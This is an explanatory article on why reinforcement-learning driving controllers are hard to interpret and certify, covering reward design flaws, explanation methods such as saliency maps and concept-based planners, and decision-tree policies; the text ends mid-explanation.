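# Reinforcement-learning controllers in autonomous driving: why they are hard to interpret and verify, and what has been proposed

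## What a reinforcement-learning controller is, and why it is hard to read and to certify

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries an action, receives a numerical reward that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Programs trained this way have beaten human champions at Go and drone racing, and over the past decade many researchers have applied the method to autonomous driving. In a vehicle, an RL controller is the function this training produces, which researchers call a policy. It takes in what the vehicle observes and outputs a steering angle, a speed, a manoeuvre or a short trajectory.

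Most current policies of this kind are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers that no engineer chose. A person cannot tell from these numbers why the car steered left or what it will do at the next bend. An authority that has to approve the car also cannot check the controller like ordinary software, where an engineer can point to the lines that carry out each requirement. Both problems get worse if the controller keeps learning while the vehicle is in use.

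### A car that learns to keep its lane

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020), Wen, Duan and colleagues trained a simulated car to stay in a 3-metre-wide lane at a constant 50 km/h.

The *state* is the description of the situation that the controller receives. Here it consists of two numbers: d, the car's sideways distance from the centre line in metres, and β, the angle in radians between the car's heading and the direction of the track. The *action* is a single number, the angle of the front wheels, up to 45 degrees either way. After each action a simple model of the car's motion computes the next state, and the training program returns a *reward*:

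r = −(100/9)d² − β²

The highest possible reward is zero, which the car gets when it is exactly on the centre line and pointing along it. A car 0.3 metres off centre gets −1, and one a metre off gets about −11.

The policy maps the state to the action. During training it is deliberately a little random. The network outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, and the program draws the wheel angle from that curve. This allows training to test angles slightly different from the current best estimate and find out whether any work better.

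Reward at a single moment is a poor guide, because the benefits of steering come later. Training therefore uses the *value function*, the total reward the policy can expect from a given state onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Wen and colleagues multiply the reward by 0.95 for each further step. Suppose two cars both start 0.3 metres off centre and pointing straight, so that each receives a first reward of −1. One holds that offset for ever and receives −1 at every step, which adds up to −20. The other halves its offset at each step, and its total is about −1.3 (ignoring the small heading term).

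Nobody knows the value function in advance, so the program has to learn it too. In *actor-critic* training, the most common arrangement in recent driving research, one network, the actor, is the policy, and a second, the critic, estimates the value of taking a given action in a given state. After a short run of driving, the program adds up the rewards the car collected, adds the critic's estimate for the point where the run ended, and compares the sum with the critic's estimate at the start. It uses the difference to correct the critic. It then adjusts the actor's parameters to make wheel angles with high estimated values more probable, and repeats the cycle. After training, engineers usually install only the actor.

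In reinforcement learning, no one supplies the correct wheel angle. This is the main difference from imitation learning, where a network copies recorded human driving. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* that it is also the attraction of reinforcement learning, because a policy that optimises long-term results can in principle drive better than the people it would otherwise copy.

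### Where the learned part sits, and the alternatives to it

A designer can put an RL policy at several levels of the driving system. A top-level policy chooses a manoeuvre (keep the lane, change lanes, yield) and leaves the execution to a conventional tracking controller. A mid-level policy outputs a target trajectory for the next few seconds. A low-level policy sets the steering angle and acceleration directly, as in the lane-keeping car. Some designs stack two policies, one that picks the manoeuvre and one that carries it out. A newer line of work, which Li and colleagues also cover, starts from a large driving model already trained by imitation and uses RL only to refine it.

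The level of control matters because an engineer can at least list everything a policy might do if it only chooses among five manoeuvres, but not if it sets the wheel angle ten times a second.

The first of two established alternatives is the rule-based controller, which engineers write as explicit rules or equations. For the lane-keeping task, it could be as short as "steer back towards the centre in proportion to d and to β", with two constants to tune. However, Wen and colleagues note that hand-written rules may not handle every traffic scenario and that trying to cover them all puts a heavy burden on the engineers.

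The other is model predictive control (MPC), which uses an explicit model of the vehicle, usually a set of physical equations. At every time step, the controller solves an optimisation problem to find the sequence of actions over a short horizon that has the lowest predicted cost, subject to written constraints. It applies the first action, measures where the vehicle ended up, and solves the problem again. In the lane-keeping case, one constraint could require d to stay between −1 and 1 metre, and anyone could find the line of the program that states it.

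*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods and finds that their strengths are nearly complementary. MPC handles constraints by construction, has a strong theory of stability, and can be adapted by changing a model parameter. RL has difficulty handling constraints, has little stability theory, and may need retraining on fresh data when the vehicle or the task changes. Its advantages are that it doesn't need a model an optimiser can use, and that a trained network computes its answer quickly and in a predictable time. An MPC solver for a nonlinear problem has no general guarantee of finishing in time or returning a usable answer.

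Performance results are mixed. Where a good model exists, MPC did better in most of the direct comparisons that Reiter and colleagues collected, by under 4% in cost in two and 16% in a third. RL did better in some cases where the model was poor, and in one set of experiments with real racing drones. Using MPC doesn't certify a controller as safe either, because its guarantees hold for its internal model and apply on the road only to the extent that the model is accurate there.

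### Reading a controller and proving something about it

Understanding an RL controller and showing that it is safe are different problems, though people often treat them as the same. Much of the research on RL controllers addresses only one of them.

Interpretability is how well a person can understand why a controller chose an action and predict what it will do. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every case that a model covers. A controller can have either without the other. For example, the rule "brake hard when an obstacle ahead is closer than 5 metres" is easy to understand, but a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop even when braking hard, so following the rule at that speed will cause a collision.

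Conversely, a safety property can be proved for a neural network that nobody can read, because the proof does not depend on reading it. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) used RL to train networks to steer a small racing car at the University of Pennsylvania along a hallway. For several of these networks, a proof tool computed all the states the car could reach and established that, in the modelled hallway, the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall during a seven-second run.

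The proof holds only for the modelled hallway, which has no reflections. In the real, unmodified hallway, reflective surfaces corrupted the distance readings, and one of the networks that passed the proof hit a wall in all ten of its runs.

A smaller network may be slightly easier to understand, but it is not necessarily easier to verify. Ivanov and colleagues observe that a large network whose output changes smoothly can be easier to verify than a small one that reacts sharply to its inputs.

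### 5,633 numbers and no requirement among them

The racing car's smallest networks illustrate what "cannot read" means. Each takes 21 distance readings from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures range with laser beams. The readings go to a layer of 64 artificial neurons, which feeds a second layer of 64, which feeds a single output, the steering angle. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed S-shaped curve.

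The network has 5,633 parameters. The first layer has 21 × 64 weights and 64 constants, or 1,408 parameters. The second has 64 × 64 weights and 64 constants, or 4,160. The output layer has 64 weights and one constant, or 65.

By present standards this is a tiny network. An engineer could print all of it on a few dozen pages, but the printout would not help them check the safety property, which is that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the wall. No weight or group of weights stands for "0.3 metres" or "wall". Almost every parameter affects the steering in almost every position, so changing one to repair the behaviour at a corner also changes the behaviour on the straight. Even for a task with only two inputs, which a hand-written rule can attempt with two constants, the lane-keeping policy of Wen and colleagues has 10,602 parameters, counted the same way.

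Conventional certification depends on tracing each safety requirement to specific code, which is hard to do with a reinforcement-learning controller. Engineers start with a hazard, such as the car leaving its lane, and write a requirement meant to prevent it. They break that down into software requirements, assign each to a module, and write the code. They then test each unit of code, each module and the whole vehicle against the requirements at that level. In a diagram, the design steps descend and the tests ascend, forming a V. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe this V-model as the pattern for software development in ISO 26262, a functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Engineers can follow the links between requirements, code and tests to find the faulty line when a test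 fails, or the code to revisit when a requirement changes.

With a neural controller, the links break near the bottom of the V. The code is a few lines that multiply and add, and those lines would be the same for a network that drives well and one that drives badly. A single test run executes all of them, so an assessor learns nothing from a measure such as "all code tested", which reaches 100% immediately. The behaviour is in the parameters, which trace back to a reward formula, a simulator and a long series of random trials. Assessors can still test the whole vehicle as before, but they lose the lower-level evidence that lets them argue from a limited number of tests to situations that nobody tested.

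Atakishiyev and colleagues list four safety problems, drawn from earlier work by Salay and colleagues on machine learning in automotive software: the model is opaque, the training examples may leave out critical situations, a measured error rate may not be reliable in practice, and the same training procedure can produce different results on different runs. The last problem appeared in the racing-car study, where Ivanov and colleagues trained three networks with the same algorithm, architecture and 21 inputs. The proof tool succeeded on two of them but had not finished the third when it reached the ten-hour limit, so an assessor cannot approve a particular controller just by approving the training process.

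Control engineering has mature methods for analysing a system without testing every case, but they are hard to apply to neural networks. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) explain why in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*. Those methods were developed for systems that someone had written down explicitly, typically as differential equations, and terms like stability and robustness were defined exactly in that setting, whereas a neural network represents its system only implicitly. They judge the step from equations to learned systems to be notably more difficult than the field's earlier step from continuous to digital control.

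### What training by reward adds

Most of the above applies to any neural network. A network that finds pedestrians in camera images has equally unreadable weights, but its test images have the pedestrians marked, so an evaluator can count how many the network missed.

An RL controller has no set of correct actions to be checked against. Steering two degrees to the left may be harmless or disastrous depending on what happens in the next five seconds, and there is often more than one acceptable choice. An evaluator can score whole drives, but each score is a sum over hundreds of actions, so a bad total does not show which action was the mistake. The critic's estimates can suggest which one it was, but the critic is also a network that learned from the same trials.

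The controller also influences what it will face next. A pedestrian detector in a test gets the same next image whatever it answers, but two steering policies that differ by a fraction of a degree drift to different places in the lane and then meet different situations. During training, a lane-keeping car that has learned to stay near the centre stops collecting experience at 1.2 metres out, where it would need it after a gust of wind. Evaluation is also harder, because recordings made under one policy are weak evidence about another. Li and colleagues describe how value estimates go wrong when a program learns from a fixed set of recordings and the new policy starts to reach situations they don't contain. Reiter and colleagues write that outside its training conditions, an RL policy may generalise to some extent, but with hardly any predictable behaviour.

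The reward is not a safety specification, even though it is the one place where the designers wrote down what they wanted. A safety requirement sets a limit, whereas a reward assigns weights to different outcomes, and training will trade one against another. The lane-keeping formula, for example, has no term that marks the edge of the lane, which is 1.5 metres from the centre. The reward is −24.7 at 1.49 metres and only slightly lower, −25.3, at 1.51 metres, where the car's centre is outside the lane.

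Wen and colleagues dealt with this by adding a second signal, a risk of 100 whenever the car leaves the lane. A third network predicts this risk, and each update must keep the expected total below a bound. In their simulations, cars trained this way stayed in the lane throughout learning, while cars trained with a standard algorithm without the constraint left it several times before the algorithm settled. Because the bound applies to the average risk, individual drives can still exceed it, and Wen and colleagues call their method "approximately safe".

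### How published rewards price a crash

The lane-keeping reward at least charges more the further the car strays. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, wanted to know how rewards in the research literature treat an actual collision. They reviewed 19 publications on RL for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and examined ten in detail, writing to the authors where the papers left things out. (They had to write often. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discounting, time step and stopping conditions.)

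Knox and colleagues' central test needs no training run. It compares the total reward collected by a car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that never leaves its parking space. Anyone would prefer the second car. Knox and colleagues could calculate the totals for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those nine the crash scored higher.

The table gives their estimates for four of the nine. Each row uses a different scale, so values can be compared only within a row.

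| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout in CARLA | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Camera-based town driving in CARLA | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

CARLA is a widely used open driving simulator, and the first row uses the reward that its creators published with it in 2017. The car earns 1 point for each metre of progress and a little for gaining speed. It loses 2 points if it is entirely in the wrong lane and, as Knox and colleagues report the term, 0.00002 points for total collision damage. A car that is wrecked halfway through a one-kilometre trip earns 500 points for progress and 3 for gaining speed, and loses 2 for the lane departure. The wreck barely changes the total because its penalty equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of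 progress.

The third row has a larger penalty, 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. But the car also gains points equal to its speed in km/h ten times a second, so at 60 km/h it recovers the 100 points in less than a fifth of a second.

This result has limits. Arriving safely scores best in every row, so a policy that could drive perfectly would gain nothing by crashing, and a car that crashes loses the reward it would have earned on the rest of the trip. One of the seven rewards came from a racing video game, where road-safety standards hardly apply. The totals also depend on assumed route lengths and speeds, though Knox and colleagues expect the qualitative result to hold under other reasonable assumptions. The problem arises when the policy cannot drive perfectly and the real choice is between a risky drive and no drive.

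Knox and colleagues calculated the collision rate at which driving and staying parked score equally under each reward. In the intersection row, if a fraction p of the attempts succeeds, the average score is 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), which equals the −1 for staying parked when p is about 0.83. Driving therefore scores higher as long as no more than roughly one crossing in six ends in a crash. Since a crossing is only about 20 metres long, that is one collision every 0.11 kilometres. Under the strictest of the nine rewards, the break-even rate is about one collision per kilometre, which they found to be 2,000 times a rough estimate of the rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

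Designers keep the penalty low so that the car can learn to drive. Early in training it crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a very large penalty, the best option may be not to move, in which case the program never learns. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens, and suggest either starting from a policy that can already drive or starting with a low penalty and raising it during training to the value the designers actually intend.

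At least 13 of the 19 papers in the sample used *reward shaping*, which is extra reward for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the lane centre or not changing lanes. Eight of the ten papers examined closely used it, and none of those eight stated which part of the reward was the real goal and which was shaping. The lane-keeping formula above also uses shaping, and it penalises a car for moving half a metre over to give a cyclist room.

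For certification, the most awkward finding may be how the rewards were designed. All eight groups of authors who described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the terms by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. An assessor tracing the network's parameters back to the reward would hope to find a requirement behind it, but in these cases would find a series of adjustments.

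The sample is several years old and consists of research prototypes, so it is weak evidence of what companies use today, but later papers do not suggest that the problem has gone away. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving rewards are often inadequately formulated, lack common standards and do not account for the driving context, and called for a framework to validate them. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that the safety terms in earlier rewards are too simple for real traffic, and proposes one that draws on existing formal models of safe driving.

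### Frozen policies and online learning

Everything above assumes that learning stops before the car goes into service. A policy whose parameters no longer change after release is a *frozen policy*. In *online learning*, the parameters keep changing from experience while the vehicle is in operation. (The RL literature also uses "online" for any training in which the program gathers fresh experience as it goes, even entirely in a simulator.) The evidence assessors collected concerns the controller now driving only if the policy is frozen; with online learning, it concerns an earlier version. Li and colleagues warn that simply retraining a policy on newly collected data can make it forget old skills or become less safe.

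## Explanations produced alongside an opaque driving network

Engineers who cannot interpret a driving network can leave it unchanged and add something that explains its actions, such as a map of the scene, a heat map over the camera image or a phrase on the dashboard. The car drives much as it did before.

It is hard to know whether to believe these explanations. An explanation is *plausible* if it fits what a person sees the car do, and *faithful* if it names what caused the action in the network's computation. Anyone watching can judge plausibility, but testing faithfulness requires changing the supposed cause and checking that the action changes with it.

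### A map drawn from 288 numbers

*Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Tomizuka, 2020) describes an RL controller trained to output a map of its surroundings while it drives. The experiments used a simulated CARLA town with about 6 km of roads and 100 other vehicles.

At each step the controller receives two images, each 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 24,576 numbers. One image comes from the front camera. The other is a view from above that shows where the LiDAR detected something, with the planned route drawn in blue.

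An encoder network compresses the images and combines them with the car's last action and the previous summary of the scene. The result is the *latent state*, a list of 288 numbers that represents the current situation. Because each latent state builds on the previous one, it can include information that no single image contains, such as another car's speed.

The 288 numbers in the latent state get their meaning from how other networks use them during training; nobody assigns it. One decoder reconstructs the two sensor images from the latent state. Another draws a bird's-eye map with the road and lane markings, the route, other road users as green boxes and the car itself as a red box. Training compares this map with the correct one from the simulator. A further network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action, and training reduces the difference between this prediction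 and the state inferred once the next images arrive. After training, the system needs only the camera and the LiDAR to produce the map.

The policy is a separate network with two layers of 256 neurons. It takes the same latent state and outputs the driving commands. Chen and colleagues trained it with soft actor-critic, a form of actor-critic training that also rewards randomness in the choice of action. The reward is one point per step for each metre per second of speed, with 200 points off for a collision and smaller deductions for speeding, leaving the lane and sharp steering. (At the target speed of 8 m/s, the car earns the 200 points back in about 25 steps.)

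Chen and colleagues compared their controller with four standard RL algorithms that had the same image-encoding layers and a memory for earlier frames. They report that in the crowded town the standard algorithms "almost do not work at all", while their controller collected far more reward. A version trained without any maps also beat the standard algorithms, so the better driving came from the compressed state rather than the map. The comparison measures only total reward, so it does not show how often each controller collided.

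Across 10,000 frames, the average difference between the map and the correct one was 0.032 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. This error is small, but road and background fill most of the picture, so a car covering 30 of the 4,096 pixels could be missing from the map and add less than 0.01 to the error.

### Two collisions, and what the map leaves open

The map was more informative when the controller crashed. In one collision at an intersection, the decoded map showed no vehicle where the other car was. Chen and colleagues suspect that low image resolution was the cause, since the car was hardly visible in the camera image too. In another crash, a vehicle was standing partly in the controller's lane, but the map showed it entirely within its own lane. Almost all the training data showed vehicles keeping to their lanes. A sharper camera image might help prevent the first kind of error,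 and more training with vehicles partly outside their lanes might help prevent the second.

Both diagnoses are about what the latent state contains. The policy and the map decoder are separate networks that read the same 288 numbers, and nothing forces them to use the same parts. If the car hits a vehicle that appears on the map, the map doesn't explain the crash. The decoder can also make mistakes, so a vehicle missing from the map may still have influenced the steering. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no intuition about how the controller makes decisions. The same problem can arise in any driving system with readable intermediate outputs, including the structured representations that Waymo uses.

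### Heat maps and the experiments behind them

A more common kind of explanation, the *saliency map*, is meant to connect the input directly to the action. It is a heat map laid over the input image, brightest where the image most affects the network's output. One way to make it is to blur a small patch, run the network again, record how much the output changes, and repeat across the image. Other methods cover whole objects, or calculate how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel.

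The brightness comes from the network's own responses, which makes the explanation look faithful, but the network may never have seen blurred patches in training. A bright area shows only that the output is sensitive to those pixels. If the pixels around a pedestrian are bright, a human observer still has to infer that the car is braking for the pedestrian.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers make that step. They found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers on RL agents that play Atari games. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further evidence.

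Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations. They used versions of two games that let an experimenter change the game's state, such as an object's position, and not just the pixels on the screen.

Atrey and colleagues tested a popular claim about agents trained to play Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The claim is that the agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim at it, and the saliency map is bright at the tunnel. If the claim were right, the bright area should move with the tunnel. When the researchers shifted the whole wall sideways, the brightness at the tunnel became weaker if the wall moved left and stronger if it moved right. Because the response depended on the tunnel's location, the map was poor evidence that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels.

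In heat maps of an agent playing the maze game Amidar, the score display was often as bright as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, such as by freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. Each change altered how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died earlier, but the brightness of the score on the heat map hardly changed.

Their last test concerned Amidar's enemies, which seemed to light up as they came near the player. The experimenters measured brightness against distance and found no substantial relation. When they moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04.

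The evidence comes from two arcade games and one training algorithm, so it does not show that saliency maps mislead in every driving network. But the maps failed in a setting much simpler than a street, and Atrey and colleagues recommend using them to form hypotheses and then testing those by experiment.

Driving researchers still present heat maps as evidence of interpretability. In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) trained a network by imitation and added a training term that spreads its activity over more of the image. With this term, the heat maps' coverage of the area of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights rose from 6–9% to 27–33%, and the driving score in the CARLA simulator rose from 53 to 62. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn conclude that better interpretability goes with safer driving.

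The added term changed both the heat maps and the driving, though, so their joint improvement does not mean that the maps explain the driving. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also correlated the amount of saliency with the network's two steering signals and found correlations of 0.12 and 0.19. Squaring these shows that saliency accounts for about 1.5% and 3.5% of the variation in the two signals.

### Making the planner decide by named concepts

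Engineers can also design the car so that it needs the explanation to make a decision. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach in a test car belonging to the robotaxi company Motional. *Nature* published the work, a collaboration with MIT, in September 2026.

Motional's experimental planner proposes a set of candidate trajectories and converts each one, together with the scene, into a list of numbers z. A final layer R uses each list to score how human-like the trajectory is, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. The planner learned this scoring from 80 hours of expert human driving through *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from demonstrations. It is therefore related to the RL controllers described so far, though it did not learn by trial and error.

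The new system, CW-Net (for "concept-wrapper network"), replaces the final layer with two others:

- original score = R(z)
- new score = R′(C(z))

Layer C converts z into probabilities for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". Layer R′ calculates the score from those probabilities alone. Kenny and colleagues trained C on scenes labelled by type and trained R′ to reproduce the original planner's choices, keeping the rest of the network frozen. The published version learned from 130 million labelled examples, according to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

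Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because nothing affects the score except through the concepts. They tested them on a closed course with an experienced safety driver. The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the display showed a peak for "approaching stopped vehicle" shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, with almost the same readings. In another test, the car stopped just before a passenger pick-up zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display indicated nearby parked cars. When the driver moved the car away from the parked cars, the car set off again.

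These physical experiments supported the display over the driver's guess. Saliency maps usually aren't tested this way. In simulation, CW-Net changed the planner's driving scores by less than 1%.

Its concept labels were much less accurate. In the 2024 preprint, C detected 77% of the cases in which a concept applied, but its precision was only 23%, so about three in four of its positive labels were wrong. Driving stayed almost the same even though the decisions supposedly rested on these labels, probably because the concept probabilities carry information that their names do not describe. R′ can use any regularity in those probabilities, even one that a name like "close to cyclist" describes poorly. The display also shows the concepts for the winning trajectory only, while the decision depends on how that trajectory compared with the others. The explanation can therefore be faithful to the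 calculation and still mislead a person about it.

A test with a cyclist exposed another limit. The car stopped safely every time, but the reading for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed and began engaging the self-driving mode at lower speeds. Later analysis found that the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit one. A separate rule-based system had stopped the car. Motional's own account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), attributes any braking to a concept that the car can name. This holds for braking by the planner, but not for the braking in this test.

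Kenny and colleagues also showed reconstructions of the three situations to 120 people online. Those who saw CW-Net's explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken first impression (an average rating of 3.37) than those who saw generic ones (5.46). The effect is large, but the researchers had picked situations where they already knew the explanation was helpful. MIT AeroAstro reports that in later online studies, based on real driving situations in Las Vegas, the explanations also improved people's predictions of what the car would do.

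### Tracing a choice back to a bad experience

CW-Net can show that the planner treated an empty road as if it held a stopped vehicle, but not how it came to do so. For an RL controller, part of the explanation is in its training. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) asked whether a driving agent's choices can be traced to particular collisions, road departures and near misses in its training log.

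Their agent is a table and not a neural network. It describes each situation by seven features, including speed, position in the lane and the gap to an object, all rounded to a few levels. For each combination, the table holds nine values, one for every pairing of left, straight or right with throttle, coast or brake. Every 0.2 seconds the car takes the action with the highest value. Training changes one value at a time, by a rule called Q-learning:

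Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + 0.98 × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward and s′ is the next situation. The rule moves the stored value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, and α sets how far it moves.

With a complete log of these updates, Irfan and colleagues could repeat the calculation exactly and edit any entry. They did this for a 232-metre CARLA loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. Using the original table, the car reached the goal from 33 of 40 test positions. It reached the goal from none of them when the table was rebuilt without the bad experiences, or with those experiences but without their penalties.

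This comparison is weaker than it looks. The bad experiences made up 22% of the updates in that part of training, and the researchers ran no control that deleted as many ordinary experiences. In four of the six training stages, deleting the bad experiences made almost no difference.

In one situation, the agent preferred steering left and braking to going straight with the throttle open, by 6.14 points. Going straight there had taken the car off the road in training episode 435. Without the update from that accident, the agent preferred going straight by 1.49 points. When the update was kept but its penalty removed, the agent still preferred steering left, but by only 0.48 points, so most of the original preference came from the penalty for that one accident.

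Irfan and colleagues analysed 47 decisions in this way, all taken shortly before one of the edited tables failed. In 46 cases they found a group of bad experiences that, when removed or stripped of their penalties, made the agent switch to the failing table's action. In 25 cases one experience was enough. Removing the same number of unrelated bad experiences never changed the choice. But deleting ordinary experiences of the rejected action also changed it in 6 of the 26 cases where there were any.

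In another test, the original table took over from a failing one at the decision in question. It reached the goal in 3 of 9 runs, and in the other six the takeover came less than a second before the car left the road. With the explaining experiences removed, it never reached the goal.

This agent's choices can be calculated directly from its logged experience, so the explanation correctly describes what it would choose given the edited log. It does not show what fresh training would have produced, since a car that had not left the road in episode 435 would have driven differently afterwards. Many choices in the full task were also close to ties, which a small edit can change. The larger obstacle is scaling the method to neural networks, where one update changes parameters that affect many situations at once. Irfan and colleagues expect that researchers would have to estimate the influence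 of each experience and check the estimates separately.

### Use in debugging and crash investigation

These methods explain only inputs that have already occurred, so they cannot establish how a car will behave in a situation that nobody has tried. CW-Net also has no output for a hazard outside its list of concepts. To establish how the car will behave in untried situations, an assessor needs a proof, or a policy that is readable by design, such as a decision tree.

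An explanation can be less reliable and still be useful for debugging, because an engineer can check it. The low cyclist reading led the team to investigate, and they found a missing input that had gone unnoticed because the car was still stopping successfully. The reading alone did not prove that the planner was ignoring cyclists, and it could have been a false alarm, given how unreliable CW-Net's labels are. The log from D'BEAST could similarly help a developer find the episode behind an odd manoeuvre.

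Crash investigators could work similarly from stored data. They would examine the sensors and the encoder first if the decoded map from the last seconds before the crash shows no vehicle where the other car was, and the policy if it does. They could then rerun the network on the recorded input with the suspected cause removed and see whether the steering or braking changes.

For this, investigators need the exact parameters the car was using at the time, which is straightforward with a frozen policy. If the car learns online, it has to store a copy of each version it uses. Investigators also need a record of which component issued each command. Without one, an investigator in the cyclist test would have wrongly attributed the stop to the planner.

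## Replacing the network with a decision tree

A decision tree is a policy made of yes-or-no tests. The controller starts at the top, compares one input with a threshold, and follows the matching branch to the next test until it reaches an end point, or leaf, that gives the action. Several research groups have trained such trees by RL, or converted trained networks into them, so that engineers can read the controller itself.

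### Four rules for following another car

Here is an invented tree that keeps a car behind another one. It has two inputs: the gap in metres, and the closing speed, which is how fast the gap is shrinking. Its depth is two, meaning that every decision takes two tests. Read aloud, its four leaves are:

- If the gap is over 40 m and the closing speed is over 10 m/s, hold speed.
- If the gap is over 40 m and the closing speed is 10 m/s or less, accelerate at 1 m/s².
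- If the gap is 40 m or less and shrinking, brake at 6 m/s².
- If the gap is 40 m or less and not shrinking, hold speed.

The rule for a large gap and a high closing speed is dangerous. A car approaching a stationary queue at 25 m/s (90 km/h) would hold its speed until it was 40 metres away. It needs 52 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s², so it would hit the queue at about 12 m/s. Moving traffic seldom produces closing speeds this high, so training might rarely reach this leaf and could leave a bad action in it. Test drives might miss the error for the same reason, but a person reading the four rules can find it with a short calculation.

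To repair the tree, an engineer changes "hold speed" in that leaf to "brake at 6 m/s²". The car now stops in time if it detects the queue at least 52 metres away, and the other three leaves are unchanged. Such a local repair is hard to make in a neural network. An assessor could also trace a requirement such as "never accelerate towards a vehicle less than 40 metres ahead" to particular leaves.

The tree also wrongly lets the car follow 5 metres behind another at motorway speed, as long as the gap isn't shrinking. Fixing this requires another test, which adds a third level to the tree.

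### Copying a trained network

The usual RL methods can't train a tree like this. They calculate how the action would respond to a tiny change in each parameter, then adjust the parameters in the direction that should increase reward. Moving a threshold from 40 to 40.001 metres nearly always leaves the action unchanged, so the calculation doesn't show which way to move it.

One solution is to train a network as usual and then copy its behaviour into a decision tree, a process called policy distillation. The simplest way is to record the network in action and fit a tree to the recordings, but this often works badly because the tree's small errors lead to situations that the recordings don't contain.

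*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) proposed VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to imitate the network. VIPER runs the network in the first round and the latest tree in each later round, and records the situations reached. It then finds the action the network would take in each situation, adds these examples to those from earlier rounds, and fits a new tree to a weighted sample of them all. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the tree that performed best.

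The weight of a situation s depends on how much a wrong action could cost there:

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the value of s under the network's policy, and the subtracted term is the value of the worst available action. On an empty straight road, the worst action might lose 1 point. Just behind a stopped lorry it might lose 50, and VIPER would then be 50 times as likely to draw that situation for its sample. A small tree cannot match the network everywhere, so the weighting makes it match best where a mistake would lose the most points.

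Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the video game Pong and on standard control problems, but not on driving. VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) for a perfect score of 21 in Pong. DAGGER, an older algorithm that queries the network in the same way but doesn't weight the states, needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed only 127 nodes, about a sixth as many as for 21. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

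A distilled tree has to replace the network in the car. If the network still controls the car and the company shows the assessor the tree, the tree is only another explanation that may not be faithful to the network.

### Training the tree directly

Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) skipped the copying step in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* by training decision trees directly from reward. Their Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs) output continuous quantities such as a steering angle or an acceleration.

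The method builds on the *soft* tree, in which each test combines all the inputs and returns a probability:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of inputs, w holds a weight for each, b sets the threshold and α sets how sharp the test is. If y is 0.7, one branch contributes 70% to the action and the other 30%. A small change in any weight changes the action slightly, so ordinary RL methods can train the tree. But a soft tree is hardly easier to read than a network, because every test involves every input and every leaf contributes to every action.

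Earlier researchers trained a soft tree, whose tests give probabilities, and then converted it to a crisp tree, whose tests give yes-or-no answers. The conversion also kept only the largest weight in each test. The resulting policy differs from the one that learned the task. On a simulated lane-keeping task with a maximum score of 500, a soft tree that Paleja and colleagues trained for comparison scored 465 before conversion and −43,526 after.

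An ICCT is crisp throughout training. Paleja and colleagues give the example of a test with inputs 2 and 3, weights 2 and 1, and b = 1. The program ignores the second input because its weight is smaller. It computes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 and takes the "yes" branch because the result is above zero. The test therefore checks whether the first input is above 0.5.

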